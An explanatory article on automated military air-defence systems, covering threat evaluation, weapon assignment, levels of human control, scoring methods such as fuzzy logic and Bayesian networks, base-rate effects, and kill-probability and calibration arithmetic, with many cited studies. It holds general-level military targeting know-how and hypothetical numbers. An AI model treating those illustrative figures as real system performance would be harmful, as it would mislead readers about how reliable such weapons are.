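# Military systems that detect threats and command weapons automatically

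## What does such a system do, from detection to command?

Some military computer systems do most of the work of defending a place against attack. They take in reports from radars and other sensors, keep a record of every object in view, rank the objects by danger, and estimate which defences would stop them. Then they either advise a commander or send the orders themselves. Armed forces use them mainly against aircraft and missiles, to protect ships, bases and cities. A decision-support system is software that gathers information and recommends actions to a human. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

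The system's central tasks are threat evaluation (judging whether an object is hostile and how dangerous it is) and weapon assignment (deciding which weapon engages which threat, and when). In *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, Roux and van Vuuren (2007) describe the whole process for ground-based air defence. They note that makers keep the inner workings of real systems secret, so the open literature describes what systems do rather than specific products.

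### One engagement at an air base

A hypothetical air base has two radars, two missile launchers, a radio jammer and a small reconnaissance drone. An object appears 60 kilometres away, heading for the runway at 250 metres a second. If nothing changes, it will arrive in four minutes.

Detection, the first step, turns raw signals (radar echoes, heat, radio emissions) into a report from each sensor of where something is and how it is moving. The base's two radars produce reports that do not quite agree, so tracking software has to decide whether they describe one aircraft or two. It combines reports of the same object into a single track, the system's running record of the object's position, course, speed and supposed identity. A bad merge harms every later step. Roux and van Vuuren cite a specialist in combining sensor data who warns that a badly chosen method can make the combined result worse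 than that of the worst single sensor.

Identification labels the track as friendly, unknown or hostile. The label depends partly on whether the aircraft keeps to agreed routes and whether it answers the defenders' coded radio challenge, which friendly aircraft do automatically. In the scheme that Roux and van Vuuren describe, an officer called the air picture manager maintains these labels and can change them. Our object has not replied and is not on an agreed route, so it is labelled "unknown".

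Only tracks labeled unknown or hostile go forward, depending on the rules of engagement, a command's orders on when, where and against whom force may be used. The later steps treat every track they receive as a threat. No later calculation in this design repeats the identification, but the operator who controls the weapons can overrule the air picture manager.

Threat evaluation takes the labelled tracks and a list of what the base is defending, gives each track a threat value (a number for its danger), and produces a ranked list. Roux and van Vuuren divide the judgement into capability, whether the object could do damage, and intent, whether it is meant to. They consider intent much harder to judge. Our object might score 0.8, while another aircraft that is crossing the area without approaching might score 0.3.

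Next the system predicts the object's flight path, compares it with what each launcher can reach, and calculates a kill probability for each pairing of launcher and target, which is the estimated chance that one shot defeats the target. Suppose launcher A gets 0.7 and launcher B, whose reach barely covers the path, gets 0.5. Senne and Condon (2007), in *Integrated Sensing and Decision Support*, put this kind of calculation at the core of their general model of decisions, which starts from an estimate of the present situation, simulates the results of each possible action, and compares them with the goal. The kill probability measures only whether the shot would work, so a launcher with a 0.7 chance against a bomber might have the same chance against an airliner on the same path.

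Weapon assignment uses the threat list, the kill probabilities and the rules of engagement to propose an engagement, such as launcher A against the first track. Once someone or something approves the proposal, it becomes an engagement order. Some systems first send a warning order so that the launcher's crew can start tracking the target before receiving permission to fire. The crew replies that it will or cannot comply, then reports that it is tracking, that it has fired, and what happened.

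The system then assesses the result. If the object is still flying, the system has to fire again or switch to another plan. Otherwise, the launcher is free for the next track. If a first attempt took 90 seconds and missed, the object would be 37.5 kilometres away and two and a half minutes from arriving, and the system would have to repeat the chain with fewer options.

Military writers usually describe the cycle from detection to command as observe, orient, decide and act, a model developed by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. Roux and van Vuuren stress that many such loops run at once, so the system may be assessing one shot while it is still identifying another object. They also relay Boyd's main lesson that the side which completes its loops faster gains a growing advantage, because the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. This advantage is much of the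 appeal of automating the cycle.

### Who receives the orders

The orders go to three kinds of unit. Weapons, such as the two launchers, try to destroy the attacker. Countermeasures defeat an attack without destroying the attacker. For example, the jammer drowns out a missile's radio signals, or a decoy draws the missile away. Reconnaissance units collect information. Ordering a radar or a drone to look at a place or object is called sensor tasking. Roux and van Vuuren count it among the actions that can end a decision cycle, since better information improves the next cycle. At our base, the sensible first order might well be to send the drone towards the unknown object.

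One unit can serve more than one purpose. An interceptor aircraft is armed, but it can also help to clarify a pilot's intent. Senne and Condon describe a regional air defence that uses interceptors and warning lights in this way when an aircraft behaves suspiciously.

A mistake in tasking a sensor is usually less serious than a mistake in commanding a weapon. A drone sent to look at something unnecessarily wastes some time and fuel, whereas a missile strike on an aircraft cannot be undone. Sensor tasking can still be dangerous. Roux and van Vuuren list emissions from a fire-control radar, the kind that aims weapons, among the signs of hostile intent, so an opponent who applies the same test may mistake a closer look with such a radar for the start of an attack.

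### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines the usual terms for human involvement. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and delivers force by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input or interaction.

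Engineers use finer grades of automation. Roux and van Vuuren adopt five levels from Mica Endsley, a researcher on how people work with machines. The levels are listed below with the matching loop terms.

| Level | What the software does | What the human does | Human's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Interprets, decides and acts | In the loop |
| Advisory | Suggests options | Chooses an option, suggested or not, and carries it out | In the loop |
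| Consensual | Recommends one option and carries it out after consent | Consents or refuses | In the loop |
| Monitored | Chooses an option and carries it out | Can veto it | On the loop |
| Fully automated | Does the whole task | Nothing | Out of the loop |

"In the loop" therefore covers everything from an officer who works out the whole answer to one who only presses a button marked "accept". A system can also have different levels of automation for different functions. Tracking may be fully automated while firing needs consent, for example. Roux and van Vuuren recommend letting operators set the level separately for each function.

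Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which loop is meant. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile that fighter aircraft carry. The missile finds its target with its own radar and calculates its own course, so the pilot is out of the loop for the interception. If the loop also includes choosing the target and deciding to release the missile, the pilot is in it. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli calls the loop idea helpful for simpler, linear systems, but an air defence with a dozen overlapping engagements is hardly simple or linear.

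The labels also do not measure how much the human contributes. Human Rights Watch counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous when the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue more generally in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement.

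### The same software as adviser and as commander

When the base's software has matched launcher A with the first track, it may show the match to an operator as a recommendation and wait, which makes it a decision-support system. If it instead sends the match as an order to a launcher that fires on receipt, the same software is part of an autonomous weapon system. The tracking, threat values and kill probabilities can be identical in both cases. On many systems, the choice between recommendation and order depends on the operating mode, a setting that fixes which steps wait for a human.

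Roux and van Vuuren report that South African doctrine required the operator of a ground-based air defence to send each engagement order by hand, while navies often ran systems of the same general type fully automatically against missiles fired from a distance. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes a newer example, the Altius drones of the American company Anduril. The drones can reportedly perform an entire mission by themselves, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still made the final decision to engage or abort. The article concludes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends on the choice to let it act as well as on its technical capacity.

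Classifying a weapon by its current mode could make the category too unstable to be useful, since the weapon would be reclassified whenever someone changed a setting. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) avoids this problem by classifying weapons by what they can be set to do, so those with both kinds of mode count as autonomous. This approach works better for a launcher and control computer supplied as one product than for stand-alone advisory software. Decision-support systems are not inherently weapons and need not be connected to equipment that could act on their output, as Nadibaidze and colleagues point out, but such a connection can be added later.

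The default may also be shifting from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", rather than systems where a human initiates them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

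### From map tables to closed chains

The sequence from detection to command was in use before computers. In the 1930s, as the German air force grew, the British government asked a team of scientists how recent science could strengthen air defence, and their work led to a network of radar stations along the south and east coasts. In *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, Roux and van Vuuren (2008) describe how servicewomen moved markers across a large map as radar reports came in, and how commanders used the map to assign fighters to bombers. They regard this as one of the first decision-support systems for threat evaluation. People carried out every step, merging the reports, ranking the threats and assigning the fighters, and they gave the orders by voice.

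In the 1950s the United States gave much of that work to computers. Its SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) network carried radar data over telephone lines to very large computers, which maintained the tracks and calculated interception courses. Operators at screens identified aircraft and chose which to intercept. Once they had chosen a target, the computer could send steering commands directly to an interceptor's autopilot or to a long-range missile.

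The next generation of systems, developed in the 1970s and fielded mostly in the 1980s, could fire without waiting for that decision. The US Navy's Phalanx gun searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires by itself once its crew has switched it to do so. Aegis, which coordinates the defence of a whole warship, and the Army's Patriot missile system also have automatic modes. In 2012, Human Rights Watch wrote that many countries had defences programmed to respond automatically to incoming munitions. By then, some offensive weapons could also detect and attack targets automatically. The Israeli Harpy, which Just Security dates to the early 1990s, is a drone that detects and destroys enemy radars.

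### Why air defence came first

Speed is an obvious reason to automate the steps from detection to command. A missile that clears the horizon 20 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in about 67 seconds, and a crew that passes each step by voice will struggle to finish in that time. The U.S. Department of Defense allows for this by exempting from its special senior review the supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against objects, not people, in "time-critical or saturation attacks". But much air defence is slower. An aircraft 200 kilometres away at 200 metres a second leaves nearly 17 minutes, enough for a radio call and a visual check by a fighter, so saving a few seconds through automation matters little. Time can run short again when many targets arrive at once, since fifty slow drones may overwhelm a crew that could handle five. Attacks on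 buildings chosen as targets usually involve no such time pressure.

The sky over a battle also holds fewer bystanders than a street does, so the system is less likely to mislabel a civilian as a threat. The risk varies by place, because airliners still fly near wars, some bases share runways with civil airports, and the defender's own aircraft must return through the same airspace. Air defences have shot down both airliners and friendly aircraft. Even when the system engages the right target, wreckage can fall on people below.

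Instruments can measure the speed, heading and height of an aircraft or missile, and a program can compare these with the typical course of an attack, which Roux and van Vuuren divide in their 2008 paper into approach, manoeuvre, attack and getaway. They note that this comparison has limits, because air forces keep their methods secret, pilots often work out the safest path as they go, and frightened crews may do something that no doctrine predicts. The system also has to infer purpose from motion. According to their 2007 review, this is hard to program because the relevant evidence may lie far apart in space and time and take almost any form, and nobody has a good model of what produces human intentions. The difficulty hardly matters against a missile in its final dive, because very little else moves like that. It matters a great deal with a lone aircraft that has strayed off its route,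 and it is worse still on the ground. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a soldier who must tell a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy combatant, and the two may be moving at the same speed in the same direction.

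## How does the system decide that something is a threat?

To decide whether an object is a threat, the system has to judge what it is, what damage it could do, and what the people behind it intend. An object's type and the damage it could do don't always reveal that intent. A foreign fighter on a training flight is able to bomb the runway, but its pilot has no intention of doing so. A light aircraft, normally a harmless type, may be packed with explosives for an attack.

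Radar does not directly supply an aircraft's identity, capability or intent. Roux and van Vuuren distinguish measured attributes, such as an aircraft's position, height, speed and course, from derived ones, which the computer works out relative to a particular defended place, such as the distance to the runway. Both are geometric, and good sensors get them nearly right. Identity is partly measurable. For example, turning jet engines leave a pattern in the radar echo that can reveal the type of aircraft, but the technique typically works at short range and the radar has to stay on the target for a long time. The system mostly determines capability by looking up what that type can carry, which doesn't show what this particular aircraft is carrying that day. No sensor measures intent, so the system has to infer it from cues, most of which also have an innocent explanation.

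| Cue | Where it comes from | What may suggest a threat | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course and speed | Repeated radar measurements | A fast, direct approach to the runway | The aircraft is about to land |
| Emissions | Receivers that pick up the aircraft's own radar | A radar type that the opponent uses | Several countries fly the same aircraft |
| Transponder reply | The defenders' coded radio challenge | No reply, or a wrong one | Broken equipment or an outdated code |
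| Flight plan and route | Filed plans and published air routes | No plan, or a track far from any route | A detour around a storm, or a plan that never arrived |

A correct reply to the coded challenge, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would also fail to reply.

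Systems need slightly different cues to assess small drones. *Integrated Sensing and Communication for Low-Altitude Security* (2026) proposes checking a drone's broadcast identifier against its physical features, comparing its path with approved routes, and using a map of sensitive sites to spot suspicious loitering. The proposed system would express possible intentions, such as straying, snooping or deliberate intrusion, only as probabilities.

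Research software can judge a target's type and intent in separate steps. In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) describe software that first sorts aircraft and missiles into eight types, then labels each one hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. They report 88% accuracy for type and 93% for intent, but this doesn't show that intent is easier to judge. They generated the data themselves and assigned the intent labels using predefined rules that combine a target's type with its movement relative to the observing aircraft. The 93% therefore measures how well the software recovers those labels, not how well it identifies a pilot's actual purpose.

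### How naval officers judge an aircraft

In the late 1980s one US warship mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat and another failed to recognise a real one. The Navy made decision support a priority, and then found that nobody had properly documented how crews assess threats. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises the studies that followed. The researchers analysed the task with naval personnel, ran experiments and built a model of the reasoning. The participants had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air defence roles in the combat centres of Aegis ships.

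The studies identified 18 cues, and participants typically used between 6 and 13 of them for any one aircraft. The researchers weighted each cue by how often and how early participants used it. The six most important, in order, were where the aircraft came from, its IFF response, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close it was to a commercial air route, and its radar emissions. Speed, distance and course were not among the top six, although they are the cues radar supplies most readily.

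Published software tends to have the opposite priorities. In *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, Taşdemir and Atan (2026) counted the criteria used in 56 earlier threat-assessment studies. Distance appeared in 49 of them and speed in 48, but IFF status in only 17 and flight plans in 8. This is partly because some equipment can't provide the other data. In *A Category Based Threat Evaluation Model Using Platform Kinematics Data*, Çöçelli and Arkın (2017) designed their method for small naval vessels that have no IFF, no receiver for emissions and no radar that measures height. They acknowledge that speed is an unreliable guide, since a fighter can fly slowly and an assault boat can stop in the middle of the ocean.

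The officers first guessed the kind of aircraft rather than simply adding up the evidence. Each kind had a template, made up of a set of relevant cues, an expected range for each cue, and a starting threat rating. An officer who thought a track was an airliner would expect it to fly high and near a commercial route. If the data fitted, the rating stayed low. If an important cue did not fit, the officer looked at more cues and adjusted the rating.

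Most worryingly, Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that participants switched to a different template when data conflicted with the one they had. Participants fitted the conflicting data into their existing template, and in about 36% of such cases they supplied an explanation for it. One conflicting item among the six main cues could change a rating, while the overall pattern of the data had less influence. So an officer might become more worried about a supposed airliner without asking whether it was an airliner. The same habit would also be dangerous if a crew had settled on "attacker", because they could explain away a civilian transponder code as a trick.

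The researchers then turned the model into a rule-based algorithm and compared its ratings with those of 17 experienced participants. The correlation was 0.708, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the algorithm's ratings fell within the range of the experts' disagreements. The reported significance level is what a standard test would give for about ten tracks, so the comparison was small. It also measured agreement with officers' opinions rather than accuracy, and an algorithm that rates aircraft as officers do will probably share their mistakes.

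Liebhaber and Feher's advice on displays follows from these habits. They recommend showing the evidence for and against a rating side by side, with the raw data, so that a crew does not rely on just the first few cues. They also prefer "high", "medium" and "low" to numbers, because air defence officers told them that numbers make a subjective judgement look more precise than it is.

### Fixed rules and weighted scores

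A fixed rule flags an aircraft when it meets a set condition. Roux and van Vuuren suggest flagging an aircraft that enters a prohibited zone, starts jamming, or suddenly departs from its own recent average speed. Such rules need thresholds and a map of the airspace, but very little knowledge of the enemy. They are also the easiest method to explain, because the screen can show which rule the aircraft broke. But they are crude. They miss an aircraft one metre outside the zone, and if a storm pushes ten airliners off course, they flag all ten. They also don't show which of two flagged aircraft is more dangerous.

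Weighted scores can rank them. Suppose the air base from the earlier example scores each track on how soon it could arrive (weight 0.5), how directly it is heading for the runway (0.3) and whether it has failed to answer the challenge (0.2), with each item running from 0 to 1. The unknown object gets 0.6 for arrival time, 1 for heading and 1 for silence:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8

The aircraft crossing the area gets inputs of 0.2, 0 and 1, for a total score of 0.3. An operator can see where each score came from. But an airliner with a dead transponder, coming in to land at the same distance and speed as the aircraft that scored 0.8, would also score 0.8. Changing the weights would not separate the two, because all three inputs are the same.

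Somebody has to decide how much each criterion counts when a system ranks threats. In *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), Sahni and Das derive these weights from pairwise judgements, such as whether altitude matters more than speed. Their six criteria require 15 such comparisons. One criterion is intent, which the method takes as an input ("strike", "bombing" or "surveillance"), so somebody must decide a threat's purpose before the method can rank it.

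Sahni and Das's sample calculation also shows how a reasonable-looking procedure can produce odd rankings. Under its rules, a close, fast, low-flying fighter on a strike mission is a "high" threat and the category "other" is a "low" one, yet in the final ranking of nine targets the fighter comes eighth and "other" comes sixth. Intent receives less than 1% of the total weight. Sahni and Das judge the method's performance satisfactory in tests against their earlier fuzzy model. An air defence officer would surely want to know why the fighter is near the bottom, and a weighted score at least lets the officer find out.

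### Fuzzy logic

To apply a rule such as "if the aircraft is close and fast, the threat is high", the system needs a definition of "close". Fuzzy logic avoids a sharp cut-off by letting a distance belong partly to more than one category. For example, an aircraft 40 kilometres away might have a membership of 0.7 in "close" and 0.3 in "medium". Several rules can then apply, so the system weights each one by how well its conditions fit and combines the results into one value.

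Mei (2013), in *Air Defense Threat Evaluation using Fuzzy Bayesian Classifier*, distinguishes this kind of vagueness from randomness, which probability measures. The radar may measure the 40 kilometres almost exactly, and the 0.7 describes only how well the word "close" fits that distance. Similarly, a fuzzy threat value of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80% chance that the aircraft will attack.

Experts have to write the fuzzy rules and choose the boundaries. Sahni and Das wrote theirs from intuition and expert opinion, then tuned them in simulation. An operator can read the rules as ordinary sentences, which is an advantage when there are a dozen of them. But the number of rules can grow quickly, since six cues with three levels each make 729 combinations. A system with gaps in its rules may behave strangely in the cases nobody thought about.

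### Bayesian networks and the rarity of attackers

A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables with a probability for each link. It might include how often hostile and friendly aircraft each fail to answer a challenge. When an observation arrives, the network updates the chance that the aircraft is hostile. It can work with whatever cues are available. Johansson and Falkman, in *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation* (2008), chose the method partly because it can handle imperfect observations.

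Roux and van Vuuren's most sophisticated model also uses probability, defining an aircraft's threat value as the chance that it will put a particular defended asset out of action. In simplified form, the model multiplies the chances that the aircraft is hostile, that it attacks if hostile, that it hits if it attacks, and that a hit does enough damage. With made-up values of 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the result is 0.072. Unlike the weighted score of 0.8, this figure has a definite meaning, and an operator can ask which factor most affects it. But the model needs detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and methods of attack, which Roux and van Vuuren call "near impossible to obtain".

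Bayesian methods also require the designer to state how common attackers are. This number, the base rate, has a large effect. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of hostile tracks and 2% of the others. Given 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile, it flags an average of 9.5 hostile tracks and 19.8 others. A second check, which is independent of the first and right 90% of the time, then examines the flagged tracks.

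| Average number of tracks | Hostile | Not hostile | Share that is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Flagged, and the second check finds "hostile" | 8.55 | 1.98 | 81% |
| Flagged, but the second check finds "not hostile" | 0.95 | 17.82 | 5% |

So a flagged track is hostile with probability 9.5/29.3, or about 32%. About two out of three flags are false, even though the classifier classifies about 98% of all tracks correctly. Software that never flagged anything would be correct for about 99% of them. The second look raises the probability to about 81% or lowers it to about 5%, depending on the result. Whether it is worth the time is part of the choice between weapons and reconnaissance.

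The improvement depends on the second look being independent of the first. If it uses the same radar data or counts the same missing transponder reply again, it may repeat the first mistake. In the worst case, it always agrees with the classifier, so the probability stays at 32% while the crew believes it has confirmation. A Bayesian network will make this error automatically if its designer has treated two related cues as independent.

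The 32% figure also depends on how many of the tracks are hostile. In a mass attack where 500 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, about 98% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. On a quiet day with only one hostile track, fewer than 5% would be. In 1992, Miller and colleagues, whose interviews with air defence officers are cited by Liebhaber and Feher, recommended that displays show base rates so that crews could see how typical an event is. That still seems like good advice, although nobody knows the base rate in the first hours of a war.

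### Neural networks and the 2026 study

A neural network replaces hand-written rules with a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers until the network's outputs match the answers in a set of examples. Experts don't have to write the rules, but someone has to supply many examples with correct answers. The network's scores are also hard to explain. An operator can change one input and see how the score changes, but there is no short list of reasons behind it.

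Taşdemir and Atan trained such a network to score air threats and reported a correlation of 0.9617 on test data. The meaning of that figure depends on how they made the answers against which the network was tested.

Taşdemir and Atan collected 223 target cases from the results tables of the 56 earlier studies, along with the threat score each study had assigned. They wanted values for 26 criteria in every case, or 5,798 in all. The studies supplied 1,552 of these, and the researchers estimated the other 4,246, nearly three-quarters, from similar cases. They then calculated their own score for each case, weighting each criterion by how often the earlier studies had used it, so distance counts about six times as much as intent. To combine the two scores, they multiplied the published score by their own and took the square root. A published 0.8 and a calculated 0.6 would give about 0.69. The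 network had to reproduce this "Combined Geometric Threat Score".

The correlation therefore shows that the network reproduced assigned scores well, but not that it predicted which aircraft would attack, because the comparison contains no record of what any aircraft later did. Reproducing the scores was also a fairly easy test, since half of the method for assigning them is a formula applied to the same 26 inputs that the network receives. The procedure for filling gaps also drew on cases with similar threat scores, so information about the scores may have leaked into the inputs. The test used about 45 cases, and 0.9617 was the best result among the four configurations reported. The others ranged from 0.89 to 0.95.

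The user also enters intent, which is one of the 26 criteria. The earlier studies supplied a value for it in only 26 of the 223 cases. In a demonstration with five aircraft, the intent field is blank and all five are already labeled "foe". The demonstration therefore ranks known enemies by danger, which is useful but much easier than deciding who is an enemy. Three of the five scores lie within about 0.01 of each other, while the network's typical test error is about 0.05, so the order of those three means little.

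Taşdemir and Atan asked 38 experts to rank 20 types of target and found large disagreements. A network that always applies the same average view would at least have the advantage of consistency. They acknowledge that they have not fully tested it on the noisy, incomplete data of real combat, and they list its black-box nature and its exposure to cyberattack as weaknesses. They also suggest that the scores could be used to prioritise automatic engagements, but the evidence in the paper is far from supporting that use.

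### Why the estimates break in war

All of these methods depend on cues keeping the meaning they had when the designer chose the rules or collected the data. A cue is informative only if hostile objects show it more often than harmless ones do. An opponent has a strong incentive to reduce that difference, either by using decoys that resemble attackers or by making attackers resemble ordinary traffic. Accuracy in a test without an active opponent is a poor guide to accuracy against one, since the opponent will look for cases that the classifier gets wrong.

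Missing data are also hard to interpret, because the reason for the gap matters. A blank transponder field may mean that the aircraft's operator refused to answer, that its equipment failed or that jamming blocked the exchange. Taşdemir and Atan raise the threat score when information is missing, so that poorly observed targets do not escape attention. This is a sensible way to decide where to look, but using the same score to decide what to shoot is risky because an airliner with an electrical failure would seem more dangerous. Filling the gap with a typical value instead makes a strange aircraft look ordinary.

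A system can also report that it is uncertain. Bhutia and colleagues argue that in high-risk settings an uncertain answer is better than a wrong one. Their software can assign belief to a group, such as "fighter or bomber", without dividing it between the two. When new evidence conflicts too strongly with earlier evidence, the software stops combining them and starts afresh. This resembles the change of template that the Navy's officers did not make. But when the answer is "uncertain", someone must still decide what to do, perhaps with a minute left.

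Unfamiliar conditions can make an estimate less accurate even when nobody is trying to deceive the system. Suppose fighting closes several air routes, so airliners fly in unusual places and at unusual heights, and the classifier flags 10% of harmless tracks instead of 2%. If 10 of 1,000 tracks are still hostile, there are now 99 false flags and 9.5 correct ones, and the chance that a flagged track is hostile falls from 32% to about 9%. The screen would look the same, and any displayed probability would still be 32% unless somebody had recalculated it.

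More data from real wars would help, but they are scarce because attacks are rare compared with ordinary flights and armed forces keep their records secret. Bhutia and colleagues found no common public dataset for military intent, so each research group tests its method on its own simulated battles, with its own definition of hostile behaviour. Çöçelli and Arkın tested their method only on synthetic scenarios.

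Even complete recordings would not establish intent, because they show only movements. *Strategic and Robust Task Allocation for Combat Objectives in Adversarial Multi-Agent Environments* (2026) uses recorded battles between human players, where the position of every vehicle is available. The training data contain no labels for intent, so the method labels a steady approach to a base as "commitment" to it and treats these labels as weak. In real air defence, the defenders' own actions also change the outcome. If an unknown aircraft turns away after a warning, the warning may have deterred an attack or corrected a lost pilot. If the defenders shoot the aircraft down, they may never learn what it would have done.

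## How does it estimate its chance of success, and how far can the estimate be trusted?

The system uses the kill probability of a single shot to estimate what several shots would achieve, so any error in that probability affects the figure the commander sees.

### Several shots and several attackers

Call the kill probability p. One shot fails with probability 1 − p. If n shots succeed or fail independently of each other, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one works is

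1 − (1 − p)^n

At the hypothetical air base, each shot from launcher A has a probability p of 0.7 of destroying the target. Two shots both fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the chance of destroying the target is 0.91. A third shot raises it to 0.973, and each extra missile adds less than the one before.

The chance of stopping every attacker falls as the number of attackers grows. If three aircraft attack and the base fires two shots at each, it stops each one with probability 0.91 and all three with probability 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.75. In *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, Wilkening (1999) considers the goal of a 50% chance that no warhead lands on an ally's cities during a whole war. He estimates the likely arsenals at 50 to 200 missiles. Even against 50, the defence would have to stop each missile with a probability of about 0.986.

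### When shots fail together

Two missiles fired at the same target usually depend on the same radar, the same software and the same track. Suppose that 10% of the time a shared fault, such as a wrong position for the target, ruins both shots. For p to stay at 0.7 overall, each shot must work with probability 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, when the fault is absent. The chance that at least one of the two works is then

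0.9 × (1 − 0.222²) ≈ 0.86

rather than 0.91. If the fault strikes each target separately, the base stops all three attackers about 63% of the time instead of 75%. Tests that fire one missile at a time would not reveal the problem, because they would show a p of 0.7 either way.

With this fault, even ten shots at one target cannot raise the chance of success above 0.9. Wilkening's model also has a ceiling, because it multiplies the chance that at least one shot works by the chance that the defence has detected, tracked and classified the target correctly and passed the data to its interceptors. If the defence mistakes a warhead for a decoy, it won't shoot at it, however many interceptors are available. A tracking error can have the same effect. At Dhahran in 1991, a Patriot battery looked in the wrong part of the sky for an incoming missile, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

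A fault can also affect every target at once. In the example, the base would then stop all three attackers about 77% of the time, compared with 63% when faults affect each target separately. But its chance of stopping none of them would rise from about 0.3% to 10%. The average number of attackers stopped is the same in both cases, so a commander who sees only the average would miss the difference.

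The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Shielded from Oversight appendix 8* (2016), gives several reasons to doubt that interceptors in the US defence against long-range missiles succeed or fail independently. The same component may fail in every interceptor, enemy countermeasures may confuse the whole defence, and one interceptor may affect another's chances. The group, which has long criticised the programme, describes an example of a shared fault in *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*. An interceptor reportedly failed a test because of a battery problem that apparently affected all interceptors of its type and of a newer type. Earlier tests under easier conditions had not exposed the problem.

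### A likely hit on the wrong target

All of this assumes that the target is hostile. When the classifier in the earlier example flags a track, the track is hostile only about 32% of the time. If hostile and harmless objects are equally easy to hit, two shots have these possible results:

| Result | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy a hostile object | 0.324 × 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Destroy a harmless object | 0.676 × 0.91 | 0.62 |
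| Destroy nothing | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The system could truthfully report a 91% chance of success for an engagement that is twice as likely to kill innocent people as to stop an attack. A better missile, with a p of 0.9, would raise the chance of destroying a harmless object to 0.67. Better identification reduces this risk. If an independent second check has raised the chance that the track is hostile to 81%, two shots with a p of 0.7 destroy a hostile object with probability 0.74 and a harmless one with probability 0.17. It therefore seems sensible to display the chance of a hit and the chance that the target is hostile separately.

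### Where the kill probability comes from

Engineers estimate p from tests, simulations and combat records. Guns and unguided rockets are the easiest weapons to model because nothing steers the projectile after firing. *Single Shot Hit Probability Computation for Air Defense Based on Error Analysis* (Yüksel, 2007) builds the estimate from errors such as those in the target's measured position, the weapon's location and aim, and the predicted flight time. Together these errors determine how widely the shots scatter.

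As a toy example, suppose shots scatter around the target in a bell curve, with the same standard deviation, σ, in both directions. The chance that a shot lands within a distance R of the centre is

1 − e^(−R²/2σ²)

If R is 1.5 metres and σ is 1 metre for every kilometre of range, the hit probability is 0.68 at one kilometre, 0.25 at two and 0.12 at three. Yüksel applied the full method to a real system and also found that the hit probability depended heavily on distance. A fixed hit probability is therefore unrealistic when the target is moving.

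Guided missiles can correct some of these errors in flight, so estimating their p requires a simulation of the missile, the radar and the target together. A simulation can cover thousands of situations that nobody could afford to test, but its designers have to specify how the enemy's missile behaves. According to Wilkening, American designers in the late 1990s apparently expected a p of about 0.80 to 0.85. He thought this might be realistic against single warheads without countermeasures, but hard to achieve against an enemy who used them.

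Combat provides the most realistic data, and the results can be much worse than expected. Wilkening puts Patriot's chance of success per shot in the 1991 Gulf War at 0.09 to 0.25, and possibly lower. Within that range, two independent shots would have stopped a missile 17% to 44% of the time. The Iraqi missiles broke up and swerved on the way down because they were badly built, not because Iraq was trying to defeat Patriot.

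### Error bounds and calibration

Suppose an interceptor hits its target in 7 out of 10 tests. The best single estimate of its hit probability, p, is 0.7, but a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.93. If the base fires two shots at each of three attackers, its chance of stopping all of them could be from 19% to 99%. With 70 hits in 100 tests, the interval for p narrows to 0.60–0.79, and the chance of stopping all three narrows to 59–87%.

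These intervals account only for chance variation in the test results. They are calculated as if the war will resemble the tests, so they leave out the possibility that the enemy's missiles will behave differently. Against a new opponent, this difference may well cause more error than chance does.

Calibration is a way to check the estimates against results. A system is well calibrated if about 70% of the shots it rates at 0.7 succeed, about 90% of those it rates at 0.9 succeed, and so on. The overall average can hide errors. Suppose a system rates 50 shots at 0.9 and another 50 at 0.5, and 35 in each group succeed. The average estimate of 0.7 matches the overall success rate of 70%, but the system was overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second. If it had rated all 100 shots at 0.7, it would have been well calibrated, but the estimates wouldn't have helped the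 crew choose between shots.

The check also needs a reliable record of what happened to each target. If the system itself records which shots succeeded, its estimates may match that record only because both contain the same error.

### Success estimates for whole plans

Planning software can estimate the probability that a course of action, the military term for a sequence of steps towards a goal, will succeed. A plan might use a drone to find an enemy launcher, then jam its radar, then strike it. If these steps have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, and all three must work, the plan has a 0.61 probability of success.

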